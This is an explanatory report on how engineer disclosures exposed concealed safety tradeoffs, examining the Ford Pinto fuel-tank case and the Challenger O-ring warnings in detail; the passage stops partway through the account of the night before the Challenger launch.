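# What worker disclosures reveal about safety tradeoffs inside engineering firms

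## What is a concealed safety tradeoff, and when does a disclosure succeed?

A safety tradeoff is a decision to accept more risk of harm in return for lower cost or weight, an earlier delivery date or better performance. Engineers make such decisions in every car, aircraft and spacecraft, and most of them are neither secret nor improper. A concealed tradeoff is one that a firm hides from the people who bear the risk or from the regulator responsible for judging it. Customers can rarely find a concealed tradeoff by looking at the finished product, so they depend on disclosure, which is an insider's report of a hazard or of concealment to someone inside or outside the firm who can act on it.

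The best-known cases include the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank caught fire in some rear-end crashes; the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986; and Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Some insiders in the car and aerospace industries have got dangerous products recalled. Others accurately warned people who could have acted, and the harm happened anyway. The same problem now arises at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders are especially badly placed to judge AI systems, partly because government agencies employ so few people with the technical knowledge.

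### How safety competes with cost, weight and time

A new car has to sell at a certain price, and an airliner has to carry a certain load a certain distance. Both must also meet safety standards and be ready by the date the firm promised. These requirements all constrain the same design. A thicker beam is stronger but heavier and more expensive, and in an aircraft extra weight means more fuel or fewer passengers. Another round of tests may find a fault, but it will take several weeks.

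NASA's *Cost Effectiveness Considerations*, a chapter of the agency's handbook for systems engineers, calls this bind the systems engineer's dilemma. Once a design is cost-effective, an engineer can lower its cost only by giving up performance or accepting more risk. Lowering the risk means giving up performance or paying more. Time in the schedule behaves like a cost. The dilemma applies only to designs with no slack left. Where slack remains, an engineer can sometimes make a product safer at no extra cost, so a manager who says that safety would cost too much may be wrong.

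Timing makes the bind worse. In the handbook's illustration, a project has spent about 15% of its lifetime costs by the end of design, but the design has committed it to about 75%. Changes get more expensive from then on, so a tester who finds a hazard late reports it when acting on it is most expensive, and often after managers have announced a date.

Nobody in a large firm sees a whole tradeoff. The designer knows which safer alternative the team rejected, the test engineer knows how the part failed in testing, and the inspector knows how far the finished parts differ from the drawing. Crash reports go to warranty staff and lawyers, who may settle claims one at a time without asking a designer whether the crashes have a common cause. Managers control the budget and schedule, but they hear about the hazard through several layers of people with reasons to play it down. *Organizational Dissidence*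 (Near and Miceli, 1985) cites studies in which less information got through as the chain of people grew longer, and others in which subordinates withheld or distorted bad news when reporting to a superior.

The split also weakens the people who do speak. According to Wilson and colleagues, several Boeing employees each saw safety hazards but did not know about one another, so none could give a full account. An insider usually has only part of the evidence and needs someone else to supply the rest.

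### An invented example

Suppose a carmaker is about to build a million cars. A steel guard over the brake line would cost $8 per car, or $8 million in all. Without it, stones will cut the line on a few cars. The test engineers estimate that each car has a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing a death this way over its life, which means two expected deaths in total.

To judge whether $8 million is too much to spend on preventing two deaths, US agencies would use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a large group of people would together pay to remove small risks adding up to one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This means an average person would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. At this value,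 preventing two deaths is worth $28.4 million, so the firm should fit the guard.

If the risk were ten times smaller, at 1 in 5 million, the expected number of deaths would fall to 0.2 and the benefit to $2.84 million, well under the $8 million cost. Leaving the guard off would then be defensible, although there would still be almost a one-in-five chance that somebody would die because the $8 part was missing. The benefit equals the cost at a risk of about 1 in 1.8 million. However safe the car, an engineer could always propose one more guard, and at some point the firm has to stop. Every car on the road therefore reflects a tradeoff between money and lives, so making one cannot be wrong in itself.

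Many people reject that conclusion when faced with an actual victim. The economist Viscusi, in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service an account of a car accident, and varied whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. Companies that valued life more highly, as government agencies do, drew larger penalties, apparently because participants started from the company's figure. Participants judged an invented case individually, so a real jury might behave differently. Still, the result gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage anyone from writing the calculation down, and an unwritten tradeoff is much harder for an insider to prove.

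What can go wrong, then, is usually one of the following:

- An indefensible valuation. The firm prices each death at $1 million, the amount it expects to pay the family in a settlement. Two deaths now "cost" $2 million and the guard looks like a waste of money. The firm has counted its own losses and left out those of the people killed. (The most famous sum of this general type is in a Ford memo that the public came to associate with the Pinto.)
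- A breach of a rule. If a safety standard requires the guard, the firm must fit it whatever the arithmetic.
- Concealment. The testers measured a risk of 1 in 500,000, and somebody wrote 1 in 5 million in the file that went to the regulator.

Concealing a risk matters even when the cost-benefit calculation is correct. The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to avoid risks they know about, and a buyer who has never heard of the exposed brake line has not agreed to take that risk.

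The position changes again once the cars are on the road. Suppose the firm left the guard off in good faith and then learned that the true risk was 1 in 500,000. Recalling the cars might cost $60 each, or $60 million in total, which is more than twice the $28.4 million benefit. If the firm considered only these figures, it would keep quiet. But US law requires manufacturers to report safety-related defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) relied on a 1977 court ruling about carburettors that caused engine fires to explain that when a defect is clearly dangerous, even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries can make the risk unreasonable. The agency does not have to wait for a death. If the exposed line counts as a defect, the firm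 would struggle to argue that brake failure is unrelated to safety.

### Dissent, disclosure and exit

An engineer who argues in a design review that the guard is worth $8 is expressing ordinary dissent. She thinks the firm is making a bad decision, but the firm is entitled to make it. Near and Miceli distinguish whistle-blowing, which concerns practices that a member of the organisation regards as illegal, immoral or illegitimate, from suggestions for improvement. By their definition, the engineer is whistle-blowing when she reports that a colleague changed the risk figure.

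She will probably start with an internal channel, such as a manager, an ethics hotline or the board. Scholars disagree about whether this is whistle-blowing. *Whistleblowing*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, uses a definition that requires the whistle-blower to contact someone she has no authorisation to contact, which rules out a memo to her own supervisor. Near and Miceli were reluctant to exclude such a memo, because any report shows that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and wants it to stop. The wider usage suits engineering cases better, since the written record of a hazard often begins with a memo to the boss. It also covers inspectors and auditors, who can get into trouble for reporting faults even though that is their job.

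An external channel is a way to report a hazard outside the firm, such as through a regulator, a legislature, a court or a journalist. NHTSA regulates car safety, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs and enforces air safety rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, enforces workplace safety rules and also handles complaints from workers, including aviation workers, who faced retaliation for reporting a hazard. An aviation worker may therefore need to report the hazard to the FAA and the retaliation to OSHA.

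Unlike a regulator, a reporter cannot order a recall or demand the test data, but can make it harder for everyone else to do nothing. A source who leaks to the press may stay anonymous, which offers some protection but can make the claim less credible. The law usually protects her less than if she had gone to a regulator.

An engineer compelled to testify, under subpoena or before a commission of inquiry, does not choose when to speak and may never have intended to. Such testimony can be the best evidence of what a firm knew, but the court or commission has often convened because people have already died.

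Finally, she can resign. Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* distinguishes exit, which means leaving an organisation in decline, from voice, which means staying to complain and press for change. Disclosure is a form of voice. A silent resignation is pure exit, and it removes from the firm one of the few people who knew about the hazard, though she can still speak after she leaves.

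People tend to complain inside the firm before they go outside it. Near and Miceli describe case studies in which most corporate whistle-blowers thought of themselves as loyal employees and went outside only after their internal complaints met with rejection and punishment. Many engineering societies' codes of ethics are consistent with this order. In *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader notes that most of these codes put public safety first, and that one society decades ago told engineers to report violations to outside authorities if they found no recourse at work. Miceli, Near and Dworkin reviewed the research in *A Word to the Wise* (2009) and concluded that threats of retaliation fail to deter many whistle-blowers and drive some of them to the media.

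### Four tests of success

Near (1995), in *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, treats effectiveness as getting the wrongdoing stopped, and describes research on the conditions for it as "woefully absent". That is the right aim, but it involves several steps, and a disclosure can fail at any of them. Four tests distinguish these steps.

A disclosure is *heard* if someone with the power to act takes it up, for instance by opening an investigation or ordering a test. A manager who only thanks the engineer and files her memo has received the disclosure but not heard it.

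A disclosure is *corroborated* if evidence that does not depend on the discloser's word confirms it. The evidence might be a test result, an internal document, a second witness's account or a regulator's finding. Requiring corroboration protects firms as well as the public, because sincere employees are sometimes mistaken.

It is *corrected* if the firm or the regulator changes the product or the practice, through a redesign, a recall or a grounding. A fine or the departure of a chief executive does not count by itself, because the hazard can remain after both.

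A disclosure is *in time* if the hazard is corrected before it does further harm. Harm done before the day of the disclosure, including deaths, does not count.

In the brake line example, the engineer sends the original test results to NHTSA in March. The agency demands the firm's data in June, and the data confirm her results. A driver dies in January when his brakes fail, and the firm recalls the cars that spring. Her disclosure passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. It was still worth making, since the recall may well prevent the other expected death. If NHTSA had ignored her until January, her warning might have gained credibility from the crash rather than from the firm's data. Warnings often gain credibility this way, after people have already been harmed.

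A disclosure can also succeed without becoming public. A firm that quietly fits a missing safety guard after an internal report has no reason to announce it, so the famous cases are a skewed sample of disclosures.

What happened to the discloser should be recorded separately from whether the disclosure succeeded. Retaliation means punishing an employee for a disclosure, and it ranges from exclusion and demotion to dismissal and lawsuits. In Near and Miceli's model, the organisation makes two decisions after a complaint: whether to halt the practice, and whether to punish the person who complained. These decisions can combine in any way, so a firm may recall a car and fire the engineer who complained, or keep her on and change nothing. Near and Miceli expected firms that depend heavily on the practice to continue it and retaliate, and employees who are hard to replace to be safer from retaliation.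 They offered these as propositions for later research, and the one early study of replaceability they cite used crude measures and got mixed results.

Counting a dismissal as a failed disclosure would also hide what potential disclosers seem to care about most. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees, in which 65% of 12,000 randomly chosen staff took part. Asked for the two most important considerations in deciding whether to report, about 80% named the prospect that a report would do some good, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. These were civil servants describing their own motives, and engineers in private firms may weigh things differently. But Miceli and colleagues found a similar pattern in the wider research, where most employees who see wrongdoing do not act on it, in many cases because they believe, often correctly, that nothing can or will be done.

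## How did the Ford Pinto's fuel tank become a scandal, and was the story true?

Ford sold the Pinto in the United States from 1970 to 1980 to compete with Volkswagen and the Japanese makers. Its petrol tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end crash could burst it. In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages, Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars, and an Indiana prosecutor charged the company with reckless homicide. Much of the best-known account is wrong, including, in large part, its claim that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to compensate burned customers than to spend $11 a car on a safer tank. Much stronger evidence shows that Ford knew the tank was weak, and it came largely from Ford's own engineers and files.

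### What Ford's crash tests found

Lee Iacocca, the Ford executive behind the Pinto, wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds, cost no more than $2,000, and was ready quickly. *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 Mother Jones article by Mark Dowie, reported that Ford allowed just under 25 months from conception to production, when 43 was normal. Making the machines that stamp and press the parts alone took about 18 months, so Ford had to start on them while engineers were still designing the car. If a crash test then exposed a fault, fixing it could mean rebuilding machinery as well as changing the design.

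The most detailed account of the tests is Tamura's (1981) appeal judgment in the main civil case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*. Because Ford was appealing a verdict it had lost, Tamura had to resolve conflicts in the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so his account gives the strongest version of the case against Ford. In his account, styling determined where the tank went, which left only nine or ten inches of crushable space behind the axle. A row of exposed bolt heads on the axle's gear housing faced the tank. When Ford ran a moving barrier into the back of prototypes at 21 mph, the impact drove the tank forward and punctured it. When Ford tested a production Pinto against a fixed barrier at the same speed, the filler neck tore away and a bolt head punctured the tank.

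Cheap changes helped protect the Pinto's fuel tank. A rubber bladder inside the tank kept fuel from leaking at 21 mph, and a Pinto with two steel side members did not leak in a 20 mph test. Tamura lists individual changes at $1.80 to $9.95 per car. For $15.30, Ford could have fitted a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle housing, a better bumper and more crush space, which together would have protected the tank in a collision with a full-sized car at 34 to 38 mph.

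Dowie had also obtained test records. He reported that only three tanks survived eleven tests, which were run before production began at an average of 31 mph. All three were in cars with extra protection. One of these cars had a one-pound, one-dollar plastic baffle between the tank and the bolts.

Ford broke no federal rule by selling the car anyway. NHTSA had proposed a fuel-leak standard for rear impacts, but it took effect only with the 1977 models, after years of objections from Ford and other carmakers. Buyers had no way to learn what the tests had shown.

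### Engineers who got no hearing

By 1971, when the Pinto was already on sale, a Ford engineer named Lou Tubben had become worried about fuel tanks. He asked his boss, who had also worked on the Pinto and shared his concern, whether he could prepare a presentation on safer designs. His boss agreed, set a date, and invited all the company's engineers and the key production planners, but only he and Tubben came.

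Dowie heard this story second-hand from another Ford engineer, who would not give his name. A Mr. Tubben, apparently the man in the story, later testified as Ford's engineering expert in the Grimshaw case and said that the Pinto met all federal regulations. He may well have believed both that the car was legal and that its tank should have been safer.

Other engineers gave Dowie different reasons for the silence. One, a senior official for many years, told him that anyone who took the tank problem to Iacocca would have been fired. Another thought the issue was boot space rather than safety. Competition over boot space was fierce, he said, and putting the tank over the axle would have left room for only one set of golf clubs. His remark describes a safety tradeoff as plainly as anything in the case, and it hardly concerns money.

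Two senior engineers had also complained to Harley Copp, a Ford engineering executive, while the car was still in development. Copp later testified that both men worried about the fuel system and that management would not change the design if doing so cost money. Tamura records that the two told Copp they were powerless. Copp thought they had either approached management and failed or had not tried because they knew its attitude.

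### How the evidence left the company

The scandal began with lawsuits. Specialists who reconstructed crashes for lawyers and insurers noticed that some people survived a collision unhurt and then burned, and they encouraged lawyers to look at the manufacturer as well as the other driver. The lawyers could demand Ford's documents, and some passed what they had to the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. The group petitioned NHTSA in 1974 to investigate the tank, but the agency found too little evidence to open a defect investigation.

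Dowie's article followed in the late summer of 1977, after the Washington Post had published *Auto Maker Shuns Safer Gas Tank* the previous December. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on legal and moral blame, traces Dowie's material to the Center for Auto Safety, while Copp said in an interview that he had been a major source. Both accounts can be right, since Dowie had hundreds of documents and several engineers willing to talk. The exposé therefore drew on insiders, documents that courts had made Ford hand over, and an advocacy group that had already failed to persuade the regulator with some of the same evidence.

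This time NHTSA opened an investigation within days. It told Ford in May 1978 that it considered the fuel system defective, and Ford announced a recall on 9 June, two days before CBS's *60 Minutes* reported on the car. Ford agreed to fit a longer filler pipe, a better seal and a plastic shield in front of the tank to keep the bolts from piercing it. The shield did the same job as the one-dollar baffle from the pre-production tests.

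It is hard to say how much of this Dowie caused. The lawsuits were multiplying anyway, and the Grimshaw jury had returned its verdict four months before the recall. But the regulator had turned down a petition backed by the lawyers' evidence in 1974, and it acted in 1977, when the evidence came with publicity.

### Harley Copp's testimony

The Grimshaw case began in May 1972, when Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A car that had braked to an estimated 28 to 37 mph hit it from behind, and the Pinto caught fire at once. Gray died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns to his face and body.

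Copp was the plaintiffs' main witness on the tank. He had run crash testing at Ford and left in 1976. The plaintiffs' lawyers first met him in January 1977 and kept his name from Ford until they called him to testify. In a private session, they told the judge that a retired Ford employee, evidently Copp, had reported surveillance, a suspected phone tap and a delayed pension, but nobody tested those claims in open court.

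He testified that Ford's top management knew the Pinto's tank could rupture at low speeds and that cheap fixes existed, but put the car into production without them to save money. Other evidence supported him. His successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. A Ford report from September 1970 identified the Pinto as the car line that would have the most difficulty meeting the proposed standard.

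The strongest document was exhibit 125, a report that Ford engineers presented to a meeting of senior executives in April 1971. It recommended waiting until 1976 to equip all the cars that needed them with rubber bladders or with padded "flak suits" around the tank. These parts would have cost $4 to $8 per car. Tamura put the saving from the delay at $20.9 million, although the extract he printed in a footnote gives $10.9 million. Ford could point to other passages in the same report, where its engineers wrote that, given recent tests, the tank probably didn't need to be moved, and that a stronger rear structure might be enough without the bladder.

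Copp also told the jury that Ford had forced him into early retirement because he spoke out on safety. Ford objected to this evidence, then cross-examined him at length to try to show that the real reasons were unexplained absences and poor work. The plaintiffs responded with evidence that he had testified to a Senate committee about the unsafe Chevrolet Corvair, talked about safety with Henry Ford II, and helped expose Ford's conduct over emissions tests.

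On appeal, Ford argued that the jury should not have heard about Copp's departure. Tamura disagreed, saying it was part of the professional background that helps a jury decide how far to trust an expert. He also considered it relevant to malice, which the plaintiffs had to prove to win punitive damages, because removing an executive for advocating safety is evidence of a firm's attitude to safety. Ford objected that a dismissal in 1976 could not prove what managers had thought roughly five years earlier. Tamura answered that Copp had been outspoken throughout his career. Judge Kaufman agreed with the outcome but did not join this part of the opinion.

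None of this established why Copp left, but it did show that retaliation carries a risk a firm's lawyers may not have considered. If Ford did push him out over safety, it turned a senior manager into a witness for the plaintiffs and gave them an argument for punitive damages.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that figure in 1981.

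### The Indiana trial

On 10 August 1978, two months after Ford announced the recall, a van hit a 1973 Pinto on an Indiana highway. Judy Ulrich, her sister Lynn and their cousin Donna, all teenagers, died. A local prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide, although the maximum penalty was a $30,000 fine.

*Is Pinto a Criminal?* describes how the evidence fared differently in this trial. Epstein, a law professor who thought the prosecution was a mistake, wrote the essay just after the trial ended. The judge excluded Ford's tests on Pintos built before 1973 because the design had changed. Copp testified again about his doubts, but the jury could not see the early test results that had done Ford so much damage in California. The two sides also disagreed about the difference in speed between the vehicles. The prosecution put it at 15 mph, which would have made the tank look terrible. A hospital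 orderly then testified that Judy Ulrich had told him, before she died, that they had stopped on the road to pick up a lost petrol cap. If the Pinto was standing still, the difference was probably much greater. The jury acquitted Ford.

### The memo and its arithmetic

A Ford memorandum called "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires" made the Pinto notorious. The magazine reproduced the memo's main table as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover*, and its calculations are short enough to redo.

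| Item | Number | Value or cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.53 million** |
| **Cost of changing cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

By these figures, the change would cost almost three times what it was worth. Dowie presented the result as Ford's reason for leaving the Pinto's tank alone, but the table covers fuel leaks when a car rolls over, and the Pinto's problem was rear impact. The 12.5 million vehicles are a year's American sales by all manufacturers, when Ford was making about half a million Pintos a year. Ford wrote the analysis around 1973, well after the Pinto went on sale, to persuade NHTSA to drop a proposed rule.

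The memo was not a secret plan to let Pinto owners burn. Ford's director of automotive safety had attached it to a letter to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent. It also did not produce the $125 million verdict in Grimshaw, because the trial judge kept it out of evidence, though he let Copp testify that Ford weighed lives against savings.

Ford's arithmetic still deserves criticism. Dowie reported that Ford had rounded its $200,000 from NHTSA's 1972 figure of $200,725 per death. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, traces it instead to typical court awards, which mainly replace the dead person's income. Using those awards to value a life is the same mistake as pricing the brake guard by settlements. The change's benefits would have matched its cost if each death had been valued at about $689,000, or roughly $3.8 million in 2013 prices. The Department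 of Transportation was using $9.1 million in 2013. People were poorer in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, but the gap is wide.

The injury count matters even more. A burns specialist told Dowie that about ten people suffer burns for each one who dies, whereas Ford had assumed one. With 1,800 injuries at $67,000 each, the benefit rises to $158 million and exceeds the cost of the change, although many of the extra burns would be less serious than the ones Ford was pricing. Dowie also objected that a $5.08 bladder would be as effective as the $11 change, but this makes less difference. The bladder would lower the cost to $63.5 million, still more than Ford's estimate of the benefit, and the tests Dowie cited for it were rear-end crashes.

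### How dangerous was the Pinto?

Dowie wrote that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people, and perhaps 900, who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. NHTSA counted 27 deaths by mid-1977 in Pintos that burned after rear-end crashes. WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto*, a columnist's correction of his own earlier claim, uses the same figure. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto*, a 2017 blog post, puts the number killed by the fires at 26. NHTSA probably missed some deaths, since its national database of fatal crashes began only in 1975, but it is unlikely to have missed several hundred.

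Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the fullest challenge to the story in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). *Polishing up the Pinto* sets out his figures. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents with fire for every million Pintos in use, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. With about two million Pintos on the road, that is about 14 fatal fire accidents a year, counting every kind of crash. Dowie had predicted 70 or more deaths a year from burning alone. Counting all causes of death, the Pinto did 8.7% better than the average subcompact in 1975 and 4.7% better in 1976.

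There is some sign that those averages hid a particular weakness. Between 1975 and 1980, the Pinto's death rate in rear-end crashes with fire was 2.74 a year per million cars, against 2.24 for comparable cars. (The article's notes give the unit as million miles, which must be a slip.) That is 22% higher, or about one extra death a year across two million cars. The comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no rear tank to rupture, and this made the Pinto look worse. But the Pinto's figures included later cars with better protection, which made the early ones look safer than they were.

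Schwartz also doubted that the design was unusual. Ford's lawyers in Indiana pointed out that well over 90% of American cars had the tank in the same place, and a prosecution expert conceded that the bumpers on several rival small cars were about as weak as the Pinto's. But the Chevrolet Vega, a direct competitor, passed rear-impact fuel tests that the Pinto failed.

### Did anyone decide to sell an unsafe car?

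The sociologists Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, examined original documents and interviewed people involved. They concluded that Ford never decided to market an unsafe vehicle. In their view, the Pinto was the routine product of separate departments inside Ford, which worked within a wider network of regulators, courts and other carmakers.

Each department could do its job properly by its own standards. Stylists placed the tank where most American cars had it. Test engineers were finding out what a proposed rule would require, so to them a leak at 21 mph meant that the car would fail a standard not yet in force. Recall staff began to receive reports of burned Pintos in 1973, reviewed them twice under their normal procedure, and found no case for action. This pattern is close to the "normalization of deviance" that another sociologist found at NASA.

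Tamura reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He described engineers signing off to their superiors, level by level, until Iacocca approved the car, and he said the test results had gone up the same chain. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lee and Ermann argue persuasively that no meeting considered whether to sell a car that those present believed to be a firetrap. But a meeting did take place in April 1971, with two vice-presidents on the list of regular attenders, and by Tamura's account those present postponed a $4 to $8 protection to save money.

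The evidence so far supports a narrower charge than the legend. Ford's tests showed that the early Pinto leaked fuel in rear impacts at around 20 mph. Its engineers knew of inexpensive parts that would help, and its executives postponed some of them to save money while the company fought the rule that would have required them. Buyers did not know this, so it was a concealed tradeoff by this report's definition. However, it killed far fewer people than Dowie claimed, and the Pinto was not much more dangerous than its rivals.

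### Why firms stopped writing it down

Epstein thought the prosecution had put Ford in an impossible position. Civil courts had begun to ask whether a carmaker had struck a reasonable balance between the cost of a safer design and the harm it would prevent. Two weeks before the Grimshaw jury began to deliberate, the California Supreme Court had included the expense of a safer alternative among the factors a jury may weigh. A firm could hardly answer the courts' question without calculating costs and benefits, and the prosecutor then presented that calculation as proof of recklessness.

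Viscusi follows the problem through later cases. A safer door latch would have cost Chrysler 50 cents more per vehicle, and after a boy's death a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. At General Motors, engineer Edward Ivey calculated in a 1973 memo that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Twenty years later, a jury that had heard about the memo awarded $101 million. Courts cut or overturned several of these awards, but that would have done little to reassure company lawyers. Jurors see a particular victim and an inexpensive part, but not the millions of buyers who would have paid for the part and never needed it.

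Viscusi argues that carmakers learned from the Pinto case to stop analysing safety on paper. When GM investigated its own failure over a faulty ignition switch in 2014, its 315-page report mentioned no safety study of the switch or of anything else, and the company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". He proposes legal protection for honest risk analyses, provided that firms value lives as regulators do. He infers that the Pinto case led to GM's silence, and calls this likely, but managers have other reasons to avoid awkward documents. The Grimshaw verdict also supports his argument less well than he suggests, because the jury punished Ford on the evidence of crash tests and a plan to delay the fixes, without seeing the famous memo.

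But if he is even partly right, the change also hurts insiders. Copp was believable because the test records and exhibit 125 supported his account.

### The Pinto and the four tests

Nobody who could order a change heard Tubben's presentation in 1971, when a change would have come before most of the deaths. The complaints Copp heard from his colleagues also went no further, as far as the trial record shows.

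The disclosures of 1977 did much better, and both a regulator and a jury took them up. The death toll and the reading of the memo were wrong, but Ford's own records corroborated the main claim, that the tank was weak and Ford knew it. Ford corrected the hazard with the recall. Whether it did so in time depends partly on whether the repair would have saved three young women in Indiana, who died in an unrepaired car after the recall was announced. A plastic shield might have saved them at 15 mph, but probably not at the speed that the defence's evidence implied.

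## Why did the Challenger engineers fail before the launch and succeed after it?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters for NASA, had worried about that joint for years. The night before the launch, they argued that it was too cold to fly, but their managers overruled them. Within a month of the accident, several of the same engineers had told investigators and reporters what happened. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported that June, drew on their evidence throughout its findings.

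### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders filled with solid fuel. The cylinders met at "field joints", where the rim of one slotted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the inside of the joint, behind a layer of putty that shielded them from the heat. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary O-ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it. The secondary O-ring was a backup.

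The Commission traced the trouble to a 1977 pressure test. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the metal parts bent away from each other by up to 0.052 inches. The O-rings therefore had to spring outwards within about six-tenths of a second to follow the moving metal, and the secondary ring might lose contact.

Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, objected at once. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the bending mattered much, and NASA flew the joint anyway. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the secondary ring was not a dependable backup, which meant a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA headquarters then waived its rule requiring a backup.

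The joint was a safety tradeoff. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly because its bid was the cheapest, and judged the technical criticisms of the bid easy to correct. Thiokol later replaced a seal layout it had picked for its better redundancy, partly because the new one made assembly much easier. The people who bore the risk did not know about it. John Young, the head of NASA's astronaut office, called the joint's seal "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about."

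### Warnings inside the company

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them, and from 1984 damage became common. The most alarming case came in January 1985, when a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, inspected the recovered boosters and found that gas had blown past the primary rings in two field joints and blackened the grease behind them. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly recalled that he had blamed the cold, and that NASA managers made him soften the point as his presentation moved up through three review boards.

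That March, Thiokol's engineers squeezed an O-ring between two plates, then pulled the plates apart at roughly the speed at which a real joint opens. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. According to Boisjoly, his managers thought these results too sensitive to release, and NASA first saw them in July.

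By then Thiokol had taken apart a booster from an April flight and found that a primary ring in the nozzle joint had never sealed. The secondary ring had held, though the gas had eroded it too. On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order--loss of human life." He asked for a full-time team to fix the problem. His boss endorsed the memo and stamped it "COMPANY PRIVATE". The transcript in Letters of Note lists Lund and four other recipients, including Allan McDonald, the director of Thiokol's booster motor project.

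The memo produced a team with very little power. Lund announced the team on 20 August, and it relied on eight to ten engineers. In October, Boisjoly complained that a purchase request passed through six to eight people before anyone placed the order. When the team asked for its own technicians, vice-president Joe Kilminster told the engineers to see each task through the company themselves. Robert Ebeling, a manager working with the team, began his October report to McDonald with the word "HELP!" Ebeling believed that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the joint, but he told only his colleagues, who he later testified were unfortunately not "the right people."

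Some of the right people heard part of the warning. In August, Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good secondary seal was "most critical", but said in the same briefing that it was safe to keep flying. In December, McDonald himself wrote to Marshall asking it to close the unsolved O-ring problem in its tracking system. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the reasons for closing it, was still working on the problem. He told the Commission that he wanted to close it "because I was asked to do it".

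### The night before the launch

A shuttle launch needed approval at several levels. Thiokol certified its boosters to Marshall, Marshall reported to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston, and Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters. At each level, the people presenting normally had to show that their part was ready to fly.

The forecast on 27 January was for an overnight low of 18°F. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings would be at 27 to 29°F by launch time. That evening its engineers presented fourteen hurriedly prepared charts to Marshall on a conference call, and Lund concluded that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

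Marshall's managers did not like Thiokol's advice against launching. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against that advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later told the Commission that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Kilminster asked for a five-minute break from the call to reconsider, and the break lasted about thirty minutes.

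In the Utah conference room, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept making their case with sketches and photographs until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly recalled in *Telecon Meeting* that only the four executives voted. Kilminster then read Marshall a list of reasons to launch, including that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Russell, who was in the room, told reporter Howard Berkes in Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) that he still regrets not saying there was a dissenting view.

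McDonald, who was at the launch site in Florida, kept arguing. He told the NASA managers with him that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* quotes him as saying that he refused to sign the launch approval. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that Kilminster signed all such papers.

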